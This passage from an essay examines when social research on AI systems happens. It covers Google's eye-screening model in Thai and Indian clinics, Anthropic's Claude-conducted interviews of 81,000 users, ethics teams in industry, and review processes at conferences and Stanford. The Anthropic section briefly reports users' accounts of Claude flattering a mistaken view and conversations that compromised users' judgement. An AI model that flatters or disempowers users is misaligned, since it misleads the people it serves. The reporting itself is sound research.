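As the quickest remedy, Beede and colleagues had the study's own rules amended so that an eye specialist reviewed each rejected photograph alongside the patient's medical records and referred the patient only if necessary. This spared some people a pointless journey, though no count has been published.

The remedy also used more of the specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save. If Thailand screened 60% of its 4.5 million patients every year and a fifth of them had a rejected photograph, specialists would have to review about 540,000 cases by hand. That may be acceptable, since they would otherwise read the photographs of all 2.7 million, but it saves much less time than one would expect from the accuracy figures.

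Lighting and working routines could also be changed. After the fieldwork, the team began holding design workshops at clinics that would get the system later, with nurses, retinal specialists and people likely to operate the camera. The clinicians designed new routines and looked for obstacles in advance, which was closer to participatory design than anything done at Pittsburgh. MIT Technology Review mentioned two further ideas: training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to cope better with imperfect photographs.

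The training data were much harder to change. Specialists had already graded the photographs, which came from EyePACS, a US dataset, and from Indian hospitals. To teach the model to read dim pictures, Google would have had to collect many more of them, pay specialists to grade them and retest the model. The system also depended on a remote server, so a clinic with a poor connection could not speed up the uploads by reorganising its work. The slow uploads are a clear example of the portability trap.

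The threshold was easier to change than either, at least technically, because it is a single number. But the field research ran alongside a trial of the model's accuracy, and changing the threshold partway through would have made the trial's results hard to interpret.

### The trial at nine sites

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients from a trial that ran at nine primary care sites from 12 December 2018 to 29 March 2020. This is evidently the trial that accompanied the fieldwork, although the fieldwork paper counts the sites differently. The system gave a recommendation on the spot, and a regional retina specialist checked every photograph as a safeguard.

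The system found 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, and the regional specialists found 84.8%. Their specificities were almost identical, at 95.4% and 95.5%. This was a stricter test than the 2019 comparison, because the trial used retina specialists, while some of the earlier graders were nurses or technicians.

In the trial, 2,412 patients (31.5%) received referrals, for reasons including retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight and unreadable photographs. The published summary does not give the number who travelled only because of an unreadable photograph. The trial also cannot show whether the fieldwork improved anything, because it began before the researchers had reported their findings and had no comparison group of clinics working without those findings.

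In a commentary published alongside the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called several of the system's advantages "implied but unproven". For example, nobody had shown that patients were more likely to see a specialist if they heard the result immediately. Yuan and Lee noted that slow internet and camera problems still had no validated solutions two years after Beede and colleagues had described them. They also pointed out that a patient who gets an accurate referral may find no specialist available.

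Later studies give some support to the claim about attendance. *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-week study at a Thai community hospital that alternated weekly between AI and manual grading. The AI led to 201 referrals among 645 patients. A specialist who checked the photographs agreed with 129 of the referrals, and 115 of those patients (89%) went to their appointment. In the manual weeks, staff referred only 11 patients on the day, and eight of them went. These numbers are too small for a useful comparison. The study had no system failures or interruptions, so a cloud service can evidently run reliably in at least one such hospital. The paper's summary does not name the AI, but two of the researchers had worked on the trial of Google's system.

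An August 2026 review, *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, cites a trial in Rwanda where attendance rose from 39.6% to 51.5% when patients received AI-supported results immediately instead of waiting for a human grader. It also describes systems that work offline, so this kind of tool need not depend on the cloud. The review still lists image quality and a shortage of follow-up care as important constraints.

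### Licensing and present use

In October 2024, Google licensed the model to three companies, Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra, for use in India and Thailand. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* gives a target of six million free screenings over 10 years, once the partners obtain local approvals. The following February, Wang (2025) announced in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy* that Thailand's share would be about one million. According to the same announcement, six million Thais have diabetes, so an average of 100,000 screenings a year would reach fewer than 2% of them each year, and most of the national programme would still rely on other methods.

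Google Research now states that patients get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes through its partnerships. That is the fastest time, but a clinic with a queue needs to know the typical time. Neither Google nor Perceptra appears to have published the accuracy, rejection rate or waiting times of the new Thai screenings.

The best evidence on routine use comes from India, where the same system had screened more than 600,000 patients. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues had ophthalmologists regrade a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites, taken between January 2019 and July 2023.

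| Evaluation | Photographs from | Disease to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored photographs | Thai programme, 2015 and 2017 | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Trial | Nine Thai sites, 2018–2020 | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Routine use | 45 Indian sites, 2019–2023 | Severe or worse retinopathy | 97.0% | 96.4% |

The rows use different definitions of disease, so the rise in the last row does not mean the model improved. In the Indian sample, the model rated four severe cases as moderate, but every patient with severe retinopathy would still have been referred.

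It also rejected 947 of the photographs (20.9%), about the same share as in the Thai clinics. The ophthalmologists considered only 596 (13.1%) unreadable, so they could read at least 351, or 37%, of the pictures the system rejected. Indian staff took up to three photographs per eye and used drops to widen the pupil if all of them failed, so some rejected pictures may have been early attempts. But the rules required a referral if either eye remained unreadable.

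Some of these photographs would be rejected even with better lighting. The system rejected 33% of photographs from people over 60 and 15% of those from younger patients, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that do not open fully.

### Too late, or in good time?

Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the research came late, and that nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights if Google had studied the clinics' routines before deploying the system. Beede and colleagues did visit the clinics before the system arrived, as Okolo mentions, but by then the model was finished. If researchers had visited while Google was still choosing its training data and deciding where the software would run, nurses could have told them about the dim rooms and slow internet.

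The preprint strengthens her case. Google and its partners had recorded an expected rejection rate of 20% before the trial began, and the rate in the clinics was almost exactly that. They did not know what happens to a patient after a rejection, and they could have learned much of this by interviewing one nurse.

Beede and colleagues present the same work as timely because it came "prior to widespread deployment". Patients had agreed to take part, doctors supervised them, and specialists checked the system's readings, so a fault that sent people on unnecessary journeys was unlikely to leave anyone with an undetected disease. This description is fair for Thailand, where the licensed screenings came years later. It fits India less well, because several clinics there were already using the system when Google announced the Thai trials in December 2018.

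The argument that the research came too late also holds only if Google would have built something different had it known earlier. The Indian figures cast some doubt on this. Brant and colleagues write that each institution could in principle have its own threshold, yet the system kept rejecting many photographs that specialists could read. The sample combines several years, so the rate may have fallen after 2020 without anyone reporting it. But if it stayed near a fifth, Google had known about the consequences for years and still accepted more wasted journeys to avoid wrong diagnoses. A hospital with plenty of specialists might make the same choice, but a rural clinic whose patients live 100 km from an eye doctor might not.

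## Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 users

In one week of December 2025, Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about how they used AI, what they wanted from it and what they feared. Because Claude conducted the interviews, Anthropic could reach far more people in far less time than Google's researchers, who learned about dim rooms and long queues by returning to 11 clinics over eight months.

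Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, calls the project the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* considers that plausible. The biggest earlier projects Anthropic found, one of them an archive of testimony about genocide, had about 60,000 participants each. Anthropic's interviews lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, but at 12 minutes each they add up to about 16,000 hours, or ten years of work for one person interviewing 30 hours a week.

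### How Claude conducts an interview

Anthropic had first tried the method on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking sites, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The method has three stages (Anthropic, 2025). First, researchers give Claude their goals and hypotheses, and Claude drafts questions, which the researchers edit. Claude then holds a text conversation with each participant, asking the planned questions and adding follow-ups based on the answers. Finally, Claude picks out quotations from the transcripts, while another AI tool groups recurring themes and counts them. Researchers check and interpret the results.

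In the large study, Claude asked people what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It then asked whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their vision or values.

The follow-up questions could change the results. Suppose an accountant says she wants AI to answer her email. That answer alone would probably count as "professional excellence", Anthropic's term for handing over routine work to concentrate on better work. Claude then asks what she hopes this would make possible, and she says she would get home in time to eat with her children. Because each person's hope went into only one category, she now counts under "time freedom" instead. Anthropic reports that many interviews took this turn. The second answer may be more honest, but people can hardly answer the follow-up question without naming a goal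 beyond the task itself.

Claude also sorted the answers, and its sorting rule affected how many people were counted as worried about unreliability. The share was 27% when Claude classified only replies to the question about concerns, and 37% when it looked for the subject anywhere in the interview.

### Hopes and harms

Professional excellence was the most common hope (19%), followed by personal transformation (14%), which includes help with mental health, and life management (14%), such as planning and remembering things. Most people (81%) said that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. Interviewees raised 2.3 concerns on average, and 11% had none.

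For five kinds of harm, Anthropic separated people who had seen the harm themselves from those who only expected it.

| Harm | Raised it | Had seen it | Expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Illusory productivity, when checking or extra work uses up the time saved | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Loss of work or income | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| Cognitive atrophy, or losing the ability to think for oneself | 17% | 8% | 9% |
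| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The third column contains evidence about harm that has already happened, based on people's own accounts. The last column contains predictions by people with no special knowledge of the labour market. A company can use these predictions to decide what to measure next.

Some of the accounts are specific enough to suggest a test. A South Korean user going through a difficult period with a friend talked to Claude instead of the friend, and lost the friendship. An American said that Claude had reinforced their mistaken view of their family's problems and should have been more critical. About 11% of interviewees, or roughly 8,700 people, worried about this kind of sycophancy.

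About 24% of teachers had observed cognitive atrophy, presumably in their students, compared with 16% of students and 4% of people in skilled trades. Teachers' reports were useful because teachers could see harm that students may not notice in themselves or may not want to admit.

Interviewees also raised concerns that a team in California might not have put first. In East Asia, 18% mentioned cognitive atrophy and only 7% mentioned surveillance, while in Western Europe 17% mentioned surveillance, an unusually high share. But nearly half of all interviewees came from North America and Western Europe, and only about 2,000 came from sub-Saharan Africa, so the worldwide averages lean towards richer countries.

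The study is more informative about who has experienced which harm than about the headline categories of concern. *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant's blog post about taking part, describes the findings as "about what you'd expect." That is fair for the headline categories, which include unsurprising concerns such as people's worries about their jobs.

### People the invitation did not reach

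The invitation to be interviewed appeared in Claude.ai, to people who had held a personal account for at least two weeks. It could not reach people who had stopped using Claude or never tried it. A translator who has lost her clients to AI, for example, may never have used a chatbot. The invitation also missed people who used Claude only through an employer's account, who may have had no choice about using it, like the Uber drivers who had to take selfies.

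Anthropic (2026) also had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and the results give some idea of what non-users would have added to the interviews. Among people who did not use AI at all, 70% worried that it would displace jobs, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. The figure for all respondents, 64%, is not comparable with the 25% of North American interviewees who brought up jobs or the economy. The survey showed people a list of 20 harms and counted even those who were only somewhat worried, while the interviewees had to think of the subject themselves.

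Researchers can't infer the views of non-users by extrapolating from those of light users. Across the American public, people who used AI more at work worried less about jobs, but interviewees who reported the largest speed-ups from AI worried more about displacement, according to Anthropic's economic analysis of the interviews.

A large sample helps with rare harms. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, 80,508 interviewees would include about 56 affected people, whereas the 12 interviews in Pittsburgh would almost certainly have included none. But those 56 people could report the harm only if they recognised it. Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations for cases where Claude's influence on someone's beliefs or actions might have seriously compromised their judgement. It found such cases in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending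 on the subject, and users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably. Such a person might well say yes if Claude asked whether AI had helped them.

### What people say and what they do

Ethnographers can check what people say by observing what they do. One interviewee, an Israeli lawyer, used AI to review contracts and feared losing the ability to read them unaided. The interview records only that fear, whereas an ethnographer in the office could see whether the lawyer still read the contracts and what happened when the AI missed a clause.

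The pilot suggested that people's accounts of how they use AI can differ from their behaviour. Of the professionals interviewed, 65% said they mainly used AI to work with them on a task, and 35% said they mainly had it do the task for them. In records of Claude conversations, people worked with Claude on 47% of tasks and had it do the task for them in 49%. The interview figures count people and the conversation figures count tasks, and they come from different groups, so the difference does not prove that anyone misdescribed their work. Anthropic mentions misdescription as a possible explanation, along with the chance that people revise Claude's output after the chat ends.

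Conversation records have the opposite weakness to interviews, because they don't show what happens outside the chat. At Duke, records of the app's use would not have revealed that nurses were waiting for more evidence before phoning a doctor. An interview conducted by Claude might have revealed this, but only if a nurse had typed something about it for Claude to follow up. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude also cannot hear when someone hesitates.

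Some of what the interviewees described would be very hard to observe. An Argentine office worker talked to an AI at three in the morning while waiting for medication to take effect. An ethnographer is unlikely to be present at that hour, and the worker might not have told a human interviewer about it. People may confide more readily in software, or they may be more polite about AI when an AI is asking, which Anthropic lists as a risk. Testing these possibilities would require human interviewers to ask the same questions.

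### From answers to changes in Claude

The study came from Anthropic's societal impacts team, a small group that Deep Ganguli built over about four years, according to the press profile *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. On its page, *Societal Impacts*, the team promises that its findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. In a description of the interviewing tool, Anthropic writes that the insights "help shape how we build Claude".

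Anthropic does not appear to have published an example of an interview finding changing a model, an evaluation or a product. In its March report, the company says that the interviews confirmed the importance of work already under way and suggested new questions. It could document such an effect by building a test from the complaint about the family quarrel and publishing the scores of successive versions of Claude.

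The closest example comes from usage records rather than the interviews. Willison quotes Anthropic staff explaining that they can look for groups of similar conversations in which Claude often refuses to help, which is a way of finding faults.

One reason for the gap may be that the complaints call for different changes. Nearly 12% of interviewees thought AI was too restricted, slightly more than the share who thought it was too agreeable. A model could satisfy both groups by refusing less and disagreeing more, but its developer would still need to know which refusals people resented, and can't learn that from the number of complaints in each category.

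The March report announced another study, on Claude's effects on wellbeing over time, which Anthropic published in December as *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched the answers with records of how they used Claude. Wellbeing was more clearly connected with how deliberately people used AI than with how much they used it.

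Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, reports that people's sense of their own capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12, and that it was the only one of four wellbeing measures to fall significantly. Among users aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, three times as much, and a quarter of them said some of their skills had declined. This fits what the teachers had described, but it doesn't establish that Claude was the cause, because everyone in the study used Claude and young adults' confidence may have dropped for other reasons.

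The interviews have also served as publicity. Anthropic (2026) retells several of the hopeful answers, but none of the complaints, in a passage of the foreword to its 2026 Public Benefit Report. One of these answers came from a Colombian worker who had found time to cook with their mother.

### Who pays for the research

In June 2026 Anthropic announced a $200 million fund for research on AI's economic effects. Euronews' *Anthropic pledges more than €170 million to study AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reported the fund alongside the company's proposals for dealing with high unemployment. Social scientists in the United States badly needed the money because the Trump administration had cut federal support for their subjects.

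That combination worries Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans. In *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart*, a New York Times article that September, they argued that AI companies were hiring social scientists away from universities and building research programmes that might put the companies' ambitions before the public interest. Tiku (2026) had described the same movement of academics in July, in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. Farrell (2026), in *How should social science think about AI?*, quotes the article's claim that the companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". The three do not accuse the companies' researchers of bad faith, but Farrell goes further than the article and suspects that some of the money is meant to make an unpopular technology easier to accept.

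In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, O'Connor (2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, asked how the $200 million would harm the social sciences. She had already helped to study the influence of an older industry, social media, on research. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports that research with ties to the platforms was also more likely to concentrate on particular topics. Companies may have sought out researchers who already worked on those topics, but either way the money would support research on some questions more than others.

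This sort of influence is difficult to detect in any single study. Anthropic has published unflattering results, such as the fall in young people's sense of capability and the YouGov finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Those results are evidence against the suspicion that it hides bad news, but they reveal less about how it chooses its questions. In the 81,000 interviews, Anthropic first asked people what they wanted AI to do, then defined harm as whatever would go against that vision, so someone who wanted less AI altogether had to object to the premise.

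Other critics complain that companies give too little. When OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on safety and wellbeing, Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, called the sum a pittance and said the research could not succeed while the company withheld the necessary information. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed its members for *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), and 72% of those studying AI considered developers' lack of transparency a major barrier. The coalition campaigns for access, so its members are likely to feel strongly about this, but money alone would not remove the barrier they describe.

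In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford and Oxford use its data, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions and analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) says that its contracts let it review the work for privacy, confidential information, material that could help people misuse Claude, and accuracy. Otherwise, the researchers could publish whatever they found. Anthropic also released the combined data from each project to the public.

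The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

The outside researchers wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and they received the categories and percentages without reading any conversations. Anthropic admits that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can check the text. Its own staff revise their questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews made that impractical for the outside researchers, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked on WildChat then failed on conversations with Claude, which people use for more serious work. Anthropic also removed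 or altered under 5% of the categories in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards.

The arrangement addresses part of the objection because people outside Anthropic chose the questions, but Anthropic still chose the participants and used its own model to read the answers. Under the terms for interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may also share answers with outside researchers, subject to participants' choices, and combine the answers with summaries of how participants use Claude. Researchers with both the answers and the summaries could check whether people who say they work alongside AI also do so in their conversations with Claude.

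## Why social research comes late, and whether coming earlier helps

Anthropic interviewed people who were already using Claude, and Google's researchers went to the Thai clinics once the eye model was complete. People who work on AI ethics inside technology companies also say that social research comes after the system is built. Most blame deadlines and incentives, and few report colleagues who think the work is worthless.

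### What people inside companies describe

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on finding or reducing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Their companies rewarded research teams for publishing papers and product teams for launching features, so both could see work on risks as a delay. Four of the six companies had a formal ethics review, but where a review was optional, only some teams used it. One research manager had a month to build a set of prompts for testing how a product could fail. A product manager explained that the people who understand a risk are usually not on the team, so someone has to find them, bring them in and explain the project before they can help.

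Only two of the 30 were engineers, so the study mostly gives one side of the argument. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports the views of product managers, who decide what goes into a product and when it ships. They cited uncertainty, a lack of incentives and responsibility spread across so many people that nobody held it. Many assumed that someone else was handling ethics, especially if their leaders had not said that every team shared responsibility for it.

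For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people at eight companies, all of whom had recently worked on AI ethics in the United States. Product teams set goals for two weeks to three months at a time, while ethics teams wanted to plan much further ahead. One interviewee said product teams nearly always thought about ethics at the very end of development. This person had therefore mostly stopped recommending slow remedies, such as collecting new data, and concentrated on fixes a team could still apply. Counting accepted recommendations would make such late advice look successful, because the adviser has mostly stopped asking for larger changes.

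*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), reviews 161 studies of people in industry. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues also found progress. Many developers in the early studies had never tested a model for fairness, but by 2024 and 2025 many teams were looking for bias while still defining the problem. Companies had also begun to involve users, though mostly after the core features were final, so users could report faults but had little influence on the design.

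Most of the evidence is what staff said in interviews, and only two of the 161 papers report controlled experiments. The interviewees were also often enthusiasts. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that research on responsible AI (RAI) has concentrated on the "champions" of this work, although many companies now expect ordinary staff to do it as well.

### Cuts to ethics teams

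Twitter laid off nearly all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Ahlawat and colleagues were conducting interviews at about that time, and several of their interviewees lost their jobs before or after taking part. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked someone else to continue part of the work as a volunteer.

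Such cuts can delay the work as well as reduce it. Many ethics teams had no formal right to know what product teams were planning, so they found out through personal contacts. One researcher, an early hire on a new ethics team, spent much of their time building these relationships. A company that lays off such a person also loses the contacts, so a successor will probably hear about new products later.

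### Four obstacles for a late finding

Some choices become hard to change as development proceeds. For example, specialists had already graded the training photographs for Google's eye model by the time researchers saw how dark the Thai clinics were. Starting social research earlier helps most with this obstacle.

Sunk cost is a different problem, because the money cannot be recovered. Suppose a company has spent $2 million on a model when an interviewer discovers a fault. Fixing it would cost $400,000 and prevent harm that the company values at $600,000. The company should fix it, and the $2 million is irrelevant because it is gone either way. Managers may still feel that a change would waste the earlier work. If the same fix would have cost $50,000 at the start, the late discovery added $350,000. A manager who says "it's too late" may mean the $350,000 or the $2 million, but only the $350,000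 is a good reason for regret.

A finding may also arrive in a form that engineers cannot use. In Pittsburgh, programmers could turn patients' questions into menu items, but they had no obvious place for what the fieldworkers had learned about violence. A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that sociologists think about harm while engineers often think about failure. The researchers therefore asked their interviewees about two methods from safety engineering. In one of them, failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists what each part of a system does, how it could fail, and what would cause the failure and follow from it. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the scores:

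priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

The eye-screening system might have produced the following entries, with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses severe disease | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| The system rejects a readable photograph, scored by an engineer | 1 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| The same failure, scored after talking to a nurse | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |

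The engineer assumes that somebody will simply take another photograph. The nurse knows that the patient may lose a day's work travelling to a specialist, and with that information the failure moves from the bottom of the list to the top. The interviewees liked the structure but doubted that they could score the likelihood of social harms. One said that you often can't tell whether a harm is 10% or 90% likely. They had heard only a five-minute introduction to each method, so their approval is weak evidence that either would work. The method also can't show whether a system should exist at all, which is the main question about software that guesses people's gender.

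A shared format may not be enough. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) examines two attempts to connect researchers with policymakers, including the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, run by NIST. The paper argues that this work depends on building relationships among academics, policymakers and practitioners, although people often urge social scientists to "translate" their findings into less technical language for officials. Three of its four authors work at Data & Society, where Elish worked when she studied Sepsis Watch, so they describe the problem largely from the researchers' side. But their argument fits what Ahlawat and colleagues heard about personal contacts, and it suggests that a researcher who arrives a month before launch will struggle even if she writes clearly.

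The remaining obstacle is that researchers lack authority. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining a major project three months before its launch and hearing, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had clear ethics guidelines and release procedures. An earlier start would not have given the scientist more authority. OpenAI's testers voiced their doubts before the GPT-4o release, and Forsythe began her fieldwork while the migraine program could still be changed.

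Many of the ethics staff did not want a veto because they thought product managers, who also have to consider cost and the benefit to users, should make the final decision. Some companies had made ethics reviews compulsory and named the people who had to approve each stage, which strengthened the staff's position in negotiations. Without such rules, staff got furthest by presenting a problem as a legal risk or a product defect. Ahlawat and colleagues warn that concerns fitting neither description rarely receive attention.

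### Good intentions in universities

For *"That's important, but..."*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively, even though academics have no product to launch and so might find it easier to think ahead. They considered consequences when required to, such as for a grant application or a conference's ethics statement. The sample is small, but the evidence is fairly credible because people seldom exaggerate their own neglect.

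Eighteen of the 20 had already worked on something that had unintended consequences after testing or release. One put a language system online, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights repairing it. Another changed research topics after reading comments on Reddit about a problem she had not considered.

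Several interviewees relied on their university's Institutional Review Board, the committee that approves research on people. But these boards protect a study's participants, and under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results. Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would misuse a prototype. Doctoral students expected their supervisors to notice problems, while some professors believed ethics courses had prepared the students to do so.

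One student's supervisor turned down an idea at the start because it could have harmful uses. Dropping it wasted almost no work, since nobody had built anything yet. But nobody will ever know whether the harm would have occurred, so it is hard for a supervisor to get credit for such a decision.

### The NeurIPS statements of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried to make researchers routinely consider the social impact of their work by requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement covering both good and bad consequences. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the official guidance was limited and that authors were unsure how reviewers would assess the statements.

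Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. If its technical reviews were strong, the organisers sent it to a group of ethics advisers. The organisers sent the advisers 13 papers, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

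The separate statement lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) explains that the next year's organisers replaced it with a checklist on responsible research after hearing that authors wanted more guidance. The checklist still covers negative impacts, along with other matters such as whether others can reproduce the results. Some of the computer scientists Do and colleagues interviewed called impact statements superficial. One said the statements make researchers think about society while writing a paper, when they should have done so while designing the study.

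Reviewers' flags have had a similar weakness. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied ICLR, another large machine learning conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They identified 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers that a reviewer had flagged for ethics, found later versions of 446, and checked whether those versions dealt with the concern.

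| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some of the changes in the 76 papers were substantial, such as removing information that identified people or adding safety tests. Other authors promised changes while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the promises after rejection. By then they had usually collected the data and run the experiments, so this pattern is consistent both with their choices already being fixed and with their being reluctant to abandon work they had already done.

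The 17% figure could be too low, since Nishi and colleagues could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. It could also overstate the flags' influence, since some of the 76 might have made the same changes anyway. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and suggest an ethics review before the full paper, when researchers can still change the experiments.

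### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University moved the review to an even earlier point, before researchers receive their money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who set up the process in 2020, describe its first year in *ESR*. It works as follows:

1. Researchers applying to the university's AI institute for a grant add a statement about the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also explain how their design will reduce those risks.
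2. The institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund on their merits.
3. At least two members of a panel read each of these proposals, one from a related field and one from a different field. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel has included anthropologists, sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists.
4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
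5. The panel makes its recommendation, and the institute releases the money once the process is complete. The panel can advise against funding, but the institute has the final say.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

Researchers on one of the large projects planned an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged. The panel pointed out that such a system might concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most at risk of dropping out. The researchers promised to test the system with diverse groups and to work with experts on educational equality. They also agreed to design it assuming a teacher would be in the room. Researchers on a project on sensing stress at work made a weaker commitment.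 They had warned that oppressive employers or repressive governments could use the technology for surveillance. The panel asked which design features would reduce that risk, and the researchers eventually promised to explain their privacy protections, and why these matter, in all their papers on the project.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and received answers from 23. Of those who answered, 58% said that the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that did not answer, the share would be about 40%, still well above the 17% of resubmitted ICLR papers with a change in methods or procedures. The comparison is rough, because the Stanford figure comes from researchers' own opinions and the ICLR figure comes from reading the papers. Some of the Stanford researchers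 had applied partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive.

Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants, reports that by November 2024 the process had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million of funding. The panel or the researchers had identified bias as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects. A warning this common does little to show which projects deserve the most attention, so its value depends on the specific change that follows.

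One team was developing software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the review's template helped the researchers realise that somebody could use the software to design poisons. They consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help.

The review takes place when a project has barely begun, so few choices are fixed and little money or work has been invested. Its link to funding also gives the panel some authority. But the panel members read proposals and do not visit the classrooms or workplaces where people would use the technology. In the first year, the panel also had no representatives of affected communities, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation. Nobody appears to have followed the funded projects to see whether they caused less harm than similar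 projects without a review.

A company could copy the arrangement by attaching a review to something that its teams need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest permission to hire staff.

### Can social scientists foresee harm?

An early review is of little use if the reviewers cannot predict what will go wrong. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested how well social scientists predict changes in society by giving 86 teams past data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and asking them to forecast monthly values for the following year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public or simple statistical models, such as one that projects the historical average forward. Teams with expertise in the subject were more accurate, but the overall result gives companies little reason to ask social scientists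 to forecast effects such as AI's influence on political polarisation over the next year.

Finding a hazard in a known setting is a different task from forecasting social change. Next year's polarisation is hard to predict because it depends on elections, wars and many other events. A researcher who asked a Thai nurse what happens after a photograph is rejected would not have had to predict anything.

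Predicting a particular experiment's result falls somewhere between these two tasks. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* reports that researchers' forecasts of one study's effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.61 on average, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The initial forecasts of 223 participants at the University of Auckland correlated at 0.38. Expertise seems to help when somebody has specified the situation, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

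This reply works better for an eye-screening system than for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list in advance all the settings where a chatbot will be used. It also doesn't address false alarms. A researcher who lists 40 hazards may include the four that matter, but the builders cannot investigate all 40 equally well. To find out how useful such lists are, someone would have to record the warnings before launch and later count the harms that occurred, including those missing from the list.

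### Participation as decoration

Bringing in users early may also do more for a company's reputation than for the users. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They note that many people already take part in machine learning without any say in it, for example by labelling images. Others attend a workshop or two, and the company then makes its decisions as before. Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation as justice" only for lasting relationships in which the people affected have real power.

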